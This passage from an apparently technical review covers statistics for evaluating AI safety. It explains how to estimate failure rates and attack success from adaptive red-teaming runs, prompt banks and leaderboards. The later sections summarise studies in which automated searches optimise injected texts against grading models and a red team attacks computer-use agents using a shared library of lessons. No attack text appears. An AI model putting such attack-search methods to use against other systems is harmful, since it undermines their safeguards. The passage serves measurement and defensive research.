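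Regrading causes a similar problem when it covers only some of the responses. Suppose 5% of responses are true failures, and an automatic grader catches 70% of them but flags 5% of the harmless responses. The graded rate is 8.25%. If people then check only the flagged responses and correct every false alarm, the rate falls to 3.5%, which is below the true rate because nobody looked for the failures the grader missed.

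Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which there was a good reason to filter responses. Huang and colleagues noticed that their grader marked some responses as harmful even though they contained only special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, and filtered them out. An evaluator can correct such errors without changing the set of prompts by applying a rule that counts every such response as a pass. Each round then still has a pass/fail outcome with its own probability given the history, and the product bound applies to the corrected failure rate. The evaluator should write the rule before seeing the run's results, or test it on a separate set of responses.

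If responses were dropped and nobody can determine why, the evaluator can still calculate a worst case by counting them all as failures. Suppose a tester ran 1,000 queries, recorded 50 failures and 910 passes, and discarded the other 40 responses. Counting those 40 as failures gives $K=90$, and with $a=-0.38$ the upper limit for the path rate rises from 7.1% to 11.8%.

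## Can logging the selection probabilities recover the rate on a fixed benchmark?

Unlike a person who invents prompts, software can draw them at random from a fixed bank and record the probability of each draw. The evaluator can then correct for the selection and estimate the rate across the whole bank, even if the software kept changing the probabilities in response to earlier answers.

### Weighting by the logged probability

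In the two-half bank, with failure rates of 60% and 2% and a bank rate of 31%, suppose the software picks the weak half with probability 0.8. Each weak prompt then has a logged propensity of 0.0016 and each sturdy one 0.0004, compared with 0.001 for a uniform draw. Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each outcome by the uniform probability divided by the logged one. The weights are 0.001/0.0016 = 0.625 for weak prompts and 0.001/0.0004 = 2.5 for sturdy ones. The average weighted outcome then has the right expected value:

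$$0.8\times0.625\times0.60+0.2\times2.5\times0.02=0.30+0.01=0.31 .$$

For example, 200 queries might include 160 weak prompts with 96 failures and 40 sturdy prompts with one failure. The raw failure rate is 48.5%, while the weighted estimate is (96 × 0.625 + 1 × 2.5)/200 = 31.25%.

To see why this works when the probabilities keep changing, write $q_t(j)$ for the logged propensity of prompt $j$ in round $t$, $N$ for the number of prompts and $p_j$ for the failure probability of prompt $j$. Given everything on record before the draw, the weighted outcome has expected value

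$$\sum_{j=1}^N q_t(j)\times\frac{1}{N q_t(j)}\times p_j=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N p_j=\theta .$$

The propensity cancels, so the expected value is $\theta$ in every round, however the software used the earlier answers. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) gives the same proof for banks divided into categories.

For the path rate, the history in round $t$ included the prompt. Here the history must end just before the software draws the prompt, so that the draw is part of the random error. The selection term, which could otherwise grow in either direction, then becomes part of a martingale centred on the bank rate. This requires every prompt in the bank to have a positive probability of being drawn in every round. Each prompt also needs a single failure probability, so the evaluator must prevent carry-over between prompts.

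The interval is the average weighted outcome plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from the sample variance of the weighted outcomes instead of the binomial formula. Because the weighted outcomes all have the same conditional mean, the practical standard error now matches the one built from $Q_n$. The interval for the 200-query run is 31.3% ± 4.8 points.

If the software always picks the weak half with probability $w$, the variance per query is

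$$\frac{0.25\times0.60}{w}+\frac{0.25\times0.02}{1-w}-0.31^2 .$$

| Probability of the weak half | Weight of a weak prompt | Weight of a sturdy prompt | Half-width at 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 11.3 points |
| 0.50 (uniform) | 1 | 1 | 6.4 points |
| 0.80 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 4.7 points |
| 0.95 | 0.526 | 10 | 5.6 points |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 50 | 10.3 points |

Uniform sampling would need about 370 queries to match the 4.7 points. Favouring the weak half helps because almost all of the bank's failures come from it, but favouring it too strongly widens the interval again because a rare failure from the sturdy half then gets a very large weight. According to Hait's formula, the best probability for a category is proportional to its share of the bank times the square root of its average squared outcome. For pass/fail outcomes that average is the failure rate, so the best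 probability for the weak half here is about 85%.

### Adding predictions

An evaluator who has tested earlier models on the same bank can often predict which prompts will cause failures. Wu and colleagues proposed an estimator in January 2026 that uses such predictions without relying on their accuracy. They call it Pro-Active Inference. In each round it computes the score

$$\phi_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat p_j+\frac{Y_t-\hat p_{I_t}}{N q_t(I_t)},$$

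where $\hat p_j$ is the current prediction for prompt $j$ and $I_t$ is the prompt that the software drew. The first term is the failure rate that the predictions imply for the whole bank. The second is a weighted correction for the error of the prediction on the prompt just asked. Its expected value is the bank rate minus the average prediction, so the predictions cancel and $\phi_t$ has expected value $\theta$. The final estimate is the average score. As with Saco's predictable scoring, the predictions and the selection probabilities may use only data from earlier rounds.

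In the two-half bank, suppose the software predicts 50% for weak prompts and 5% for sturdy ones, and picks from the weak half with probability 0.8. The average prediction across the bank is 27.5%.

| Event | Probability | Weighted outcome | Score with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak prompt, failure | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.5875 |
| weak prompt, pass | 0.320 | 0 | −0.0375 |
| sturdy prompt, failure | 0.004 | 2.5 | 2.65 |
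| sturdy prompt, pass | 0.196 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Expected value | | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Half-width at 200 queries | | 4.7 points | 4.4 points |

Poor predictions make the interval wider but don't bias the estimate. With uniform sampling and perfect predictions, the half-width is 5.0 points. If the software swapped the two halves, predicting 2% for weak prompts and 60% for sturdy ones, the half-width would be 9.5 points, but the scores would still average 31%.

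Wu and colleagues get their predictions from a statistical model that gives each question and each language model a list of numbers, fitted to the results of older models. They update the new model's numbers after each answer. Their selection rule first favours questions whose answers reveal most about the new model, then shifts towards questions with uncertain outcomes. Under their assumptions, the best selection probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$. They also mix in uniform sampling, 5% by default, so that no question's selection probability becomes too small.

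They tested the method on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using about 2,200 older models for the predictions and 2,200 newer ones for the test. The two question banks had about 12,000 and 9,500 questions. With complete records for the older models, the method needed only a quarter to a fifth as many queries as uniform sampling to reach the same interval width. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 queries gave the same width as about 7,500 uniform ones. Coverage stayed close to 95%. The reduction in queries was much smaller when only 0.1% of the older results were available. These figures exclude the queries used to tune the method on other models.

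The fivefold saving is partly due to a weak baseline. The "uniform sampling" in this comparison keeps each question independently with probability $n/N$ and divides the number of correct answers by the planned sample size $n$, not the number of questions it kept. Its variance is proportional to the accuracy $\theta$, whereas an ordinary sample mean's is proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)$. For a model that answers half of the questions correctly, the ordinary mean needs half as many queries, so a fivefold saving becomes about two-and-a-half-fold. The best of the other baselines, which also used the older results, needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many queries as the new method.

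The coverage guarantee is a limit theorem that explicitly assumes variance stabilization, so it doesn't apply to designs whose variance has a random limit. The assumption is reasonable if the predictions converge, because the selection probabilities then approach the same values in every run.

Wu and colleagues also tried the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which gives a bound that holds at every sample size. With 1,200 queries and 5% uniform sampling, the half-width was 1.57, or 157 percentage points, which is wider than the whole range from 0 to 100%. The bound is this wide because it allows for an error as large as the largest possible weight in every round. A question's probability can be as low as $0.05/N$, which corresponds to a weight of 20, so the half-width is $20\times\sqrt{2\log 40/1200}=1.57$.

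### Sampling without replacement

The January method draws with replacement, so the software may ask the same question twice. If the model's result on each question is fixed, the second answer adds no information. Excluding questions already asked while keeping the same formula would be wrong, because the probabilities would sum to one across only the remaining questions, and the weighted correction would no longer refer to the whole bank.

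*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, October 2026) solved this by changing the first term of the score to use the known result for every question already asked and the prediction for every other question. The correction then has to estimate only the total prediction error among the remaining questions. A weighted draw from those questions does this, so the conditional mean is again the bank's average result. On both question banks from the January study, this version was consistently more efficient than the old one.

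They also improved the variance estimator. The original formula substitutes a running estimate for the unknown bank average, and at small budgets it sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow. The new version adds the average of the squared corrections, each multiplied by

$$\sum_{k=s}^{n-1}\frac1{k^2}$$

for the correction made in round $s$. This factor is about 1.6 in the first round and roughly $1/s$ later, so it mainly increases the contribution of the early rounds, when the running estimate is least reliable. The extra term is never negative and disappears as the sample grows.

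The target is the average of fixed results. If responses are random, that average is the failure rate in one complete pass through the bank, which can differ slightly from the bank rate. In the two-half bank, the failure rate over a pass through all 1,000 prompts has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points around 31%. An interval for the bank rate has to account for that variation, which matters more as the sample approaches the size of the bank.

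The new study covered eight datasets, most unrelated to language models, and budgets from 2.5% to 25% of each dataset. On seven datasets, coverage was close to 95%. On five of those seven, the method beat the same weak version of uniform sampling at every budget, but it did considerably worse on the other two, a set of compounds tested against HIV and a survey about online scams. On three datasets, it also lost to uniform selection combined with the same kind of predictions. The first update tended to make the predictions worse on all three, and keeping the original predictions throughout reversed the result. An evaluator who plans to update predictions during a run should therefore first check on an older model that updating helps.

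### Stabilizing weights

Logging gives every score the right mean, but the variance still depends on the selection probabilities, which depend on earlier results. In the two-half bank, the variance per query of a plain weighted outcome is 0.12 if the software favours the weak half with probability 0.8, and 0.66 if unlucky early results lead it to favour the sturdy half instead. The limit theorems can then fail as they did in the counterexample to Saco's theorem, where the platform chose the later variance based on the size of the early error.

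One solution is to give each round a second weight that makes its variance approximately constant. Bibaut and Kallus describe versions that Hadad and colleagues and Bibaut and colleagues published in 2021. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^n\omega_t\phi_t}{\sum_{t=1}^n\omega_t},\qquad \omega_t\approx\frac{1}{\text{standard deviation of }\phi_t\text{ given the history}} .$$

The software must fix $\omega_t$ before it draws the prompt, so that the terms $\omega_t(\phi_t-\theta)$ are still martingale differences. Each term has a conditional variance of about one, so the conditional variances add up to about $n$ in every run, and the ordinary martingale central limit theorem applies.

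In the counterexample, the variance per unit was 20 in the first half, then either 16.25 or 46.25 in the second. With stabilizing weights, both halves contribute equally to the final error in every run. The statistic becomes $(Z_1+Z_2)/\sqrt2$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the standardized errors of the two halves, and this is standard normal even though the platform looked at $Z_1$. The interval is no wider than the one around the plain average, and in the high-variance runs it is about 6% narrower because the noisier scores get less weight.

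The evaluator has to estimate each standard deviation from earlier rounds, which is difficult because there is only one observation per round. Bibaut and colleagues reweight the earlier outcomes to estimate the variance under the new selection probabilities. This works because the selection probabilities change between rounds but the distribution of the outcomes doesn't. In the two-half bank, the evaluator could insert the failure rates observed so far into the variance formula. For the mean of a single arm, Hadad and colleagues avoid estimating the standard deviations by using the square root of the arm's selection probability as $\omega_t$, since the variance of a weighted outcome is roughly inversely proportional to that probability.

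Stabilizing weights work for a planned sample size and still require reasonably large selection probabilities. Bibaut and colleagues require that the probabilities fall no faster than about $1/\sqrt t$. For an evaluator whose software adapts strongly, though, the weights are a worthwhile safeguard because they need no additional queries.

### Confidence sequences for a question bank

An evaluator who wants to stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough needs a confidence sequence. The scores $\phi_t$ suit this purpose because they all have the same conditional mean. For each candidate value $m$ of the bank rate, start with a capital of 1 and multiply it in every round by

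$$1+\lambda_t(\phi_t-m),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen before the draw. If $m$ is the true rate, the average multiplier is 1, and by Ville's inequality the capital ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The confidence sequence consists of the candidates whose capital is still below 20.

In July 2026, Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied which questions to ask so that this set shrinks quickly. The capital must never become negative, which limits the size of the bet. With $h$ as the smallest selection probability in the round, the largest positive bet is

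$$\lambda_t=\frac{1}{m+1/(Nh)} .$$

For $m=0.31$ in the two-half bank, the limit on the bet is 0.76 under uniform sampling but 0.36 if the software picks the weak half with probability 0.8. With smaller bets, the capital for false candidates grows more slowly, which removes some of the benefit of choosing informative prompts.

Hsu and Shekhar used a second construction, based on likelihood ratios. For each candidate $m$, it compares the predicted failure probabilities with the closest set of probabilities that average to $m$. It was less sensitive than the first to small selection probabilities but more sensitive to wrong predictions.

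They compared both constructions on simulated banks by counting the queries each needed to reach a target width. In one experiment with 500 questions, the software had every question's true probability. Even so, the betting method needed many more queries with the selection rule designed to speed it up than with uniform sampling. In further experiments that used predictions instead of true probabilities, no selection rule was best in every setting, and uniform sampling was competitive in all five settings for the betting method.

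This fits the calculation for the two-half bank, where perfect predictions reduce the variance per query from 0.214 to 0.130 under uniform sampling, and the best selection rule reduces it further only to 0.099. Most of the reduction comes from the predictions. Uniform sampling keeps that part, avoids large weights, and makes the logging trivial, so an evaluator with a moderately sized bank should probably start with uniform sampling and predictions.

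*CELEUS* (2026) combines betting with a score for sampling without replacement. The score has the same form as the October score of Wu and colleagues, but its predictions come from a separate model and stay fixed during the run. The evaluation stops once the interval reaches a target width. In experiments on language models, this took 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than the baselines. Using predictions from small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to evaluate much larger ones reduced the number of samples by a further 10–23% compared with a version without predictions.

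*CELEUS* also extends the interval from the bank to the wider population from which the bank was drawn. The width this adds depends on the size of the bank, not on how many of its prompts the evaluator asks. For a bank of 1,000 prompts, it is 4.7 points on each side if the bank interval and the extension share the 5% error probability equally. An interval for the bank rate doesn't need this extra width.

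Some evaluations need only a decision, such as which $K$ models in a group are best or whether a particular model is among them. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026), published in November, gives a method for making these decisions. The questions are drawn independently at random, and the method adapts by choosing which models answer each one. Because it doesn't favor difficult questions, it needs no question weights. For each possible decision, it bets on the difference between two weighted averages of the models' scores on the same question, which cancels any difficulty the models share. It skips models whose position is already clear, but as a check it queries every model at question $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt t$.

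Kuang and Xia tested groups of 15 models on six benchmarks. Their method needed 35.5–38.4% fewer model queries to find the top five than an earlier method that also drops models during the run, and 45.6–68.4% fewer to decide whether one given model belonged to the top five. A developer could use the same approach to check whether a new model is among the safest in a group, but it gives no interval for that model's failure rate.

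### Prompts with zero or tiny probability

Computerized adaptive testing, used in school and admission exams, usually selects the question that is most informative about the test taker's ability under a statistical model. If the program always selects that question, its selection probability is one and every other question's is zero. Weighting can't make up for answers the program had no chance of collecting.

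For example, suppose the software always picks the prompt whose predicted failure probability is closest to 50%. In the two-half bank, it would choose weak prompts every time. Even with a perfect estimate of their 60% failure rate, the bank rate could be anywhere from 30%, if sturdy prompts never fail, to 80%, if they always do. An adaptive exam infers the missing answers from a statistical model of how answers to different questions are related, so its error bar is only as good as that model. The January study by Wu and colleagues also derives a rule of this kind, for learning about a new model quickly, but it turns the ranking into probabilities and adds uniform sampling before selecting prompts.

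A small amount of uniform sampling makes the estimate unbiased but can leave it imprecise. If the software uses the top-ranked prompt in 95% of rounds and a uniform draw in the other 5%, it selects from the weak half 97.5% of the time. The half-width at 200 queries is then 7.0 points, wider than the 6.4 points from uniform sampling alone. With uniform draws in half of the rounds, the half-width is 4.9 points. Wu and colleagues used this larger share in their October experiments.

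The worst case is when the software rarely picks prompts that do cause failures. Suppose misleading early results make it pick the weak half with probability 0.01, which gives each prompt in that half a weight of 50. The true standard error at 200 queries is 27 points. But in 30% of runs, no prompt from the weak half produces a failure. The estimate is then about 1%, and the Studentized interval runs from roughly 0% to 2%. Coverage is about 70%, and nearly all of the intervals that miss the true rate make the model look far safer than it is.

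Wu and colleagues observed the same pattern in their eighth dataset, which contains 142,404 credit card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. At the smallest budget, 2.5% of the transactions, their interval covered the true rate in 64.6% of runs. Two other methods that use predictions to choose transactions covered it in 82.0% and 63.4% of runs, and uniform selection covered it in 92.1%. They suspect the cause was 39 fraudulent transactions that the model had given a fraud probability below 1%. The software seldom selected these, and a run that missed them underestimated both the fraud rate and its own standard error.

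Safety failures are often about as rare as fraud in this dataset, and the unexpected ones matter most. An evaluator who expects only a few failures should therefore keep the selection probabilities close to uniform, even if this widens the interval.

### Wrong logs

Inverse-probability weighting assumes that the logged probability is the one the software used. Saco tested what happens when the two differ in Design D, the simulation in which the treatment probabilities change after every 100 units. One analysis used the logged probabilities, and another used 0.5 for every unit. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals under the two adaptive rules.

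| Units | Rule | Logged probabilities | Assuming 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ε-greedy | 93.4% | 43.3% |
| 500 | ε-greedy | 95.1% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | ε-greedy | 94.7% | 0.5% |
| 250 | softmax | 91.6% | 39.5% |
| 500 | softmax | 94.7% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | softmax | 94.7% | 0.9% |

With 500 units under the ε-greedy rule, the wrong analysis overestimated the effect by 0.87 on average, more than twice the interval's half-width. More data narrowed the interval but did not correct the overestimate.

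Smaller mistakes can be just as serious when a run is long. If the program picks the weak half with probability 0.8 but logs 0.7, the weighted estimate averages 35% instead of 31%. After 2,000 queries, that gap is nearly five standard errors. This can happen if the program logs a probability and then adjusts it, for example to keep it within fixed limits. Saco therefore requires the program to log the number it passed to its random number generator.

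An evaluator can check the log by grouping rounds with similar logged probabilities and comparing those probabilities with how often the software made each choice. For a bank of prompts, the evaluator can more simply check the average weight, which should be one because $\sum_j q_t(j)\times\frac{1}{Nq_t(j)}=1$. With the wrong log in the example, the average is about 0.90, and 200 queries are enough to show the discrepancy clearly.

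Such checks can reveal errors but can't prove that the log is correct. Suppose the weak prompts differ in difficulty and the software favours the harder ones, but the log records a uniform draw within each half. The two halves still appear in the right proportions, and the weights average one. But if the weak prompts the software selects fail 70% of the time instead of 60%, the estimate is 36%.

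## What can be reported when no selection probabilities exist?

When a red-teamer writes each prompt from scratch, the evaluator has no selection probabilities to reweight by. There may not even be a prompt bank whose failure rate could be estimated. Chouldechova and colleagues note that an attack success rate estimates a population quantity only if someone has specified a distribution of harmful goals, the criteria for success, and the attacker's resources. Even if the evaluator has specified a bank, the log of a freely written run doesn't determine the bank's failure rate.

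### Two banks with the same log

Suppose two very large banks of prompts each contain weak prompts, which fail 60% of the time, and sturdy prompts, which fail 2% of the time. A prompt's wording doesn't reveal which kind it is.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weak prompts | 50% | 20% |
| Tester's habits | equally likely to think of any prompt | four times as likely to think of a given weak prompt as a given sturdy one |
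| Chance that the next prompt is weak | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the next round fails | 31% | 31% |
| Bank rate | 31% | 13.6% |

Each possible sequence of passes and failures has the same probability under A as under B. If 200 queries produce 62 failures, the binomial interval is 24.6% to 37.4% in both cases, which is right for A and far too high for B.

A different formula can't fix this, because any rule that turns the log into an interval produces each interval equally often for both banks. If 95% of the intervals contain 31% and 95% contain 13.6%, then at least 90% contain both values and are therefore at least 17.4 points wide. This argument doesn't depend on the number of queries, so a longer run doesn't help.

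More extreme selection habits widen the range of possible bank rates. If 1% of the bank is weak and the tester is 99 times as likely to think of a weak prompt, half of the tester's prompts are still weak, but the bank rate is 2.6%. If 99% of the bank is weak and the tester is 99 times less likely to think of a weak prompt, the bank rate is 59.4%. An interval that allows for both habits would usually have to include every rate from 2.6% to 59.4%.

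Selection probabilities would settle the matter, because weighting by them would give 31% for bank A and 13.6% for bank B.

### Worst-case bounds

Without selection probabilities, the evaluator can still work out the lowest and highest possible values of the bank rate. Suppose a tester picks 200 prompts by hand from a bank of 1,000, and 45 of them fail. For simplicity, assume the model always answers a given prompt in the same way. The bank rate is then 4.5% if none of the other 800 prompts would fail, and 84.5% if all of them would.

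In general, if the tester covers a fraction $f$ of the bank and the average failure probability of those prompts is $\bar p$, then

$$f\bar p\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;f\bar p+(1-f).$$

The width of this range is the untested share of the bank, here 80 points. It shrinks to five points if the tester covers 950 of the 1,000 prompts. If responses are random, $\bar p$ has its own error, but an error of ±5.8 points in $\bar p$ moves each end of the range by only 1.2 points when $f$ is 0.2. A tester who writes every prompt from scratch may have covered none of the bank, in which case the range is 0% to 100%.

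An evaluator can narrow the range with assumptions about the untested prompts or with more data.

| What the evaluator knows or assumes about the 800 untested prompts | Bank rate |
|---|---|
| nothing | 4.5% to 84.5% |
| they fail between half and twice as often as the tested ones | 13.5% to 40.5% |
| they fail at most as often as the tested ones | 4.5% to 22.5% |
| 2 of 50 drawn at random failed | 5.4% to 15.3% |

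The two middle rows depend on a judgement about the tester's skill, which can't be confirmed from the log. The last row avoids this judgement by applying the 95% Wilson interval for 2 failures in 50 (1.1% to 13.5%) to the untested 80% of the bank. Fifty random queries reduce the width from 80 percentage points to 10, so random draws are a much better use of effort than refining the bounds.

### A reserved random share

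The evaluator can plan for such draws before the run begins. Suppose a red-teaming run has 1,000 rounds. Software uses 200 of them to send prompts drawn uniformly from a fixed bank, and the tester chooses the prompts for the other 800 freely. If 20 of the 200 random prompts fail, the estimated failure rate for the bank is 10%, with a 95% interval of ±4.2 points (or 6.6% to 14.9% using the Wilson method). The tester's choices don't affect this estimate because it excludes the other 800 rounds.

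Hait uses the term "target sampling" for when the software draws prompts from the same distribution that defines the bank rate. Every weight then equals one, and the ordinary average is unbiased. The distribution needn't be uniform. A developer who cares about everyday use could draw topics in proportion to how often users raise them.

The software has to make the random draws, and the tester mustn't replace or skip any of them. The evaluator should fix the number of random draws in advance. The tester may use the random results as ideas for the other rounds, because this doesn't change later random draws.

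As with any bank rate, the evaluator also has to prevent carry-over between prompts, and the developer shouldn't patch the model during the run. Hait makes the equivalent assumption that the average outcome in a category doesn't depend on the past. If the random draws are spread over the whole run, the evaluator can roughly check for changes by comparing the first 100 draws with the last 100, but at a failure rate of 10%, only a shift of about 8 percentage points would stand out.

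The drawback is that 200 random rounds find few unusual failures. A weakness that affects one prompt in a thousand appears in only about 18% of such samples. Using all 1,000 rounds for random draws would narrow the interval to ±1.9 points but leave none for a search. Splitting the rounds between random draws and a search gives the evaluator both an estimate for the bank and failures that random sampling would probably have missed.

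Separate estimates for each category need far more data. Hait calculates that building the overall interval by adding up simultaneous intervals for $J$ equal categories widens it by a factor of at least $\sqrt J$, plus an allowance for making $J$ statements at once. With 10 categories of 20 draws each, the half-width would be about 19 points instead of 4.2. An evaluator who needs only the bank rate should therefore pool the draws.

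### Freezing what the search found

The evaluator often cares more about the prompts the tester found than about a bank. The search results overstate how well those prompts work, because the tester kept only prompts that had worked. Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from the two-half bank with a 31% failure rate, sends each once, and keeps the ones that failed. About 97% of the kept prompts are weak, so if the tester re-sends all the kept prompts in fresh conversations, they fail 58% of the time, compared with 100% in the original log.

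The remedy is to stop the search, freeze its results and test them on new data. Gros and Gleave (2026) did this in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, which compares five prompt layouts for models that grade other models' answers. For each combination of task, grading model and layout, they ran 18 automated searches, using three attacker models with six random seeds each. Each search scored seven candidate texts on the same 20 items. They then tested the best candidate from each search on 60 items that the search had not used.

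The separate items matter because scores on 20 items are noisy. If all seven candidates truly worked on 30% of items and their errors were independent, the best of the seven scores would average about 44%. On 60 new items, the chosen candidate's score would average 30%, with an interval of ±11.6 points.

This interval applies to one fixed text and the population from which the items came. It requires that the items be a random sample from that population and that nobody change the text after seeing the new results. Some prompts only make sense for a single request, so they can't be tried on new items. The evaluator can still re-send such a prompt many times to estimate that prompt's failure probability.

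### The winner's curse

Choosing the best of several noisy scores produces an upward bias known as the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) studies this bias when a developer tests many configurations of a model, such as different instructions or worked examples, on a set of benchmark items and reports the highest score. The developer uses the same items to choose the configuration and to measure its performance.

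In one of their simulations, every configuration was equally good and the developer scored each on 500 items. With one configuration, the nominal 95% interval covered the true score 95.7% of the time. With 50, the winning score was 4.29 points too high on average and coverage fell to 49.3%. Every miss occurred because the interval was centred too high. The standard error wasn't too small, since it was 1.58 times the actual spread of the winning scores.

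Reporting only the lowest observed failure rate can make a model look too safe. If a developer tries 50 system prompts, each with a true failure rate of 10%, on 500 test prompts, the lowest observed rate will be about 7%.

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called SIREN. The developer ends the search, freezes a shortlist of configurations and sets aside a separate pool of items. SIREN splits this pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the configurations, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and the other half to measure their weighted average performance. The estimate is the average over the ten splits. Its interval comes from a bootstrap, which simulates how much the estimate would vary with different items. The bootstrap accounts for each item's effect on both the weights and the measured scores.

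Tests of SIREN used maths and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with eleven open-weight models and two search methods. Across the combinations of subject and search method, the winning scores averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it.

These figures exaggerate the advantage, because the reference is the value of SIREN's own weighting rule. At the setting Zhang and colleagues used, that rule is almost flat, and a configuration that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, so any real advantage the winner has over the others is counted as error. When Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the winning score and 0.24 for SIREN. The simulation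 is better evidence for the winner's curse than these experiments are.

The guarantee also applies only once the search has ended and the shortlist is fixed. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. For a red team that has found one promising prompt, a single test on new items is simpler and more direct.

Leaderboards have the same bias, because the model in first place is partly there by luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this bias by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark and ranking the models again. Each time, they measure how far the top model's score on the drawn tasks exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale down the average excess to account for the larger number of tasks in the full benchmark.

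Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Xu and colleagues tested the method by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and measuring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

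This method could also correct the failure rate of the model that appears safest on a shared set of prompts. It can't correct a red-team log, because it needs every candidate's result on every task, and a red-teamer who drops an idea after two attempts never collects most of those results.

### Repeating the whole run

Estimating the procedure rate requires repeated runs. If 13 of 20 independent runs succeed within their budget, the estimate is 65% and the Wilson interval is 43% to 82%, no matter how the tester adapted within each run.

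The runs must be independent. Software can restart with an empty memory before each run, but a person who attacks the same model 20 times will learn from earlier runs. Twenty people who each do one run are a better sample, and the quantity being estimated is then the success rate of people like them. The model must also stay the same across all runs.

Estimating a rate of 65% to within ±5 points takes about 350 runs, but even a few repeated runs can show how much the results vary. In Tava's experiment, the binomial interval around each run's success rate is only about ±0.5 points, but the three rates ranged from 17.3% to 33.5%. If we treat them as three draws from a normal distribution, the average rate over repeated runs is 25% ± 20 points. The binomial intervals describe the prompts within each run and do not measure how much another run would differ.

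### Turns, cases and runs

The unit for a standard error should be whatever a repetition of the study would draw afresh. This is a run if the claim is about new runs, or a task (which papers often call a case) if the claim is about new tasks. A single turn in a conversation is rarely suitable for either claim, because each turn builds on the previous ones and the tester often stops after a success. Turns can be the unit for the path rate because it is defined with the run's prompts and their order held fixed.

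The choice of unit makes a large difference in the data from Gros and Gleave. For one layout with GPT-5.4 grading maths answers, the texts from the 18 searches succeeded on an average of 28% of test items. Treating the 18 × 60 = 1,080 results as independent would give an interval of ±2.7 points. But the success rates had a standard deviation of 36 points between searches, because some searches found a text that worked on almost every item and others found nothing useful. Using the search as the unit gives an interval of about ±17 points.

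Gros and Gleave take this into account with a bootstrap of 10,000 repetitions. Each repetition resamples the test items and, within each attacker model, whole searches. It uses the same items for every layout, so differences in item difficulty largely cancel in comparisons. The estimated difference between the layout above and one of its alternatives was 31.6 points, with an interval from 13.1 to 49.9. These intervals account for variation across seeds and items but not across attackers, because every repetition uses the same three attacker models.

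In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an automated red-team on agents that operate a computer, with 50 cases and up to ten attempts per case. They counted a case as one success if any attempt succeeded, which avoids treating related attempts as independent observations. On Claude Opus 4.8, the red-team succeeded in 12 of 50 cases, with a Wilson interval of 14.3% to 37.4%.

They compare two methods by counting the cases in which only one succeeded. On Claude Opus 4.8, their method succeeded in six cases where a rival method failed, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, the probability of a split this uneven would be $2\times(1/2)^6=3.1\%$. Correcting for nine comparisons raises this to 4.7%, just below the usual 5% threshold. With five such cases instead of six, even the uncorrected probability would be 6.3%.

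The cases weren't independent, though, because the red team kept a shared library of lessons from failed attempts and could use each lesson immediately on other cases. Xiong and colleagues therefore call their intervals and tests "nominal". They note that the results may depend on task order and suggest repeating the procedure in random orders as a future check.

Shared lessons can make a case-level interval much too narrow. Suppose half of all runs produce a useful lesson early and then succeed in 40% of cases, while the other half never do and succeed in 10%. The average success rate over repeated runs is 25%. The Wilson interval from one run of 50 cases contains 25% only about 28% of the time, because one run gives no information about the other kind of run.

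If the tester finishes each case before starting the next, the path-rate bound for adaptive runs still applies, with cases in place of queries. For 12 successes in 50 cases, it gives an interval of 10.2% to 42.4% if the evaluator planned for about 12 successes. This interval is for the average success probability of these cases in this order, with the lessons available at the time. The red team of Xiong and colleagues instead went through all unsolved cases once per round for up to ten rounds, so a lesson from the last case could help with the first. A case's result might depend on cases that come after it in the list, so the argument for the bound no longer holds case by case.

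The earlier limit for runs without failures also applies to cases. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small-scale adaptive search against its defence for tool-using agents succeeded on none of 30 targets. If the search finished each target before moving on, the average success probability for those targets is below 9.5% with 95% confidence.

Freezing the lessons removes the dependence between cases. Xiong and colleagues also froze their library and tested it on 50 new cases, with one attempt each. On Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was 48% with the library and 28% without it. The Wilson interval for 24 successes in 50 is 34.8% to 61.5%, and it applies to this particular library.

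But all 50 of those cases used the same kind of user task, so resampling them can't show how the results would vary across other kinds. When cases come from several kinds of task, the evaluator can resample whole groups or use the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends for related questions. Suppose 50 cases come from ten groups of five, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the mean outcome is then $1+4\times0.3=2.2$ times as large as for independent cases, so the 50 cases give about as much information as 23 independent ones. The effect of dependence can be smaller. Xu and colleagues repeated their SWE-bench analysis with resampling schemes that allow for dependence between tasks, and their corrections were broadly similar.

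Published studies tend to resample cases or searches within a single study instead of repeating the whole procedure, partly because repeating it is expensive. Xiong and colleagues put the cost of one feedback round at about $150 to $250 for the Claude models. At the upper price, 20 repetitions of ten rounds would cost about $50,000. Testing a frozen library on new cases takes only one round, but it can't measure how much the library would change if the search were run again.
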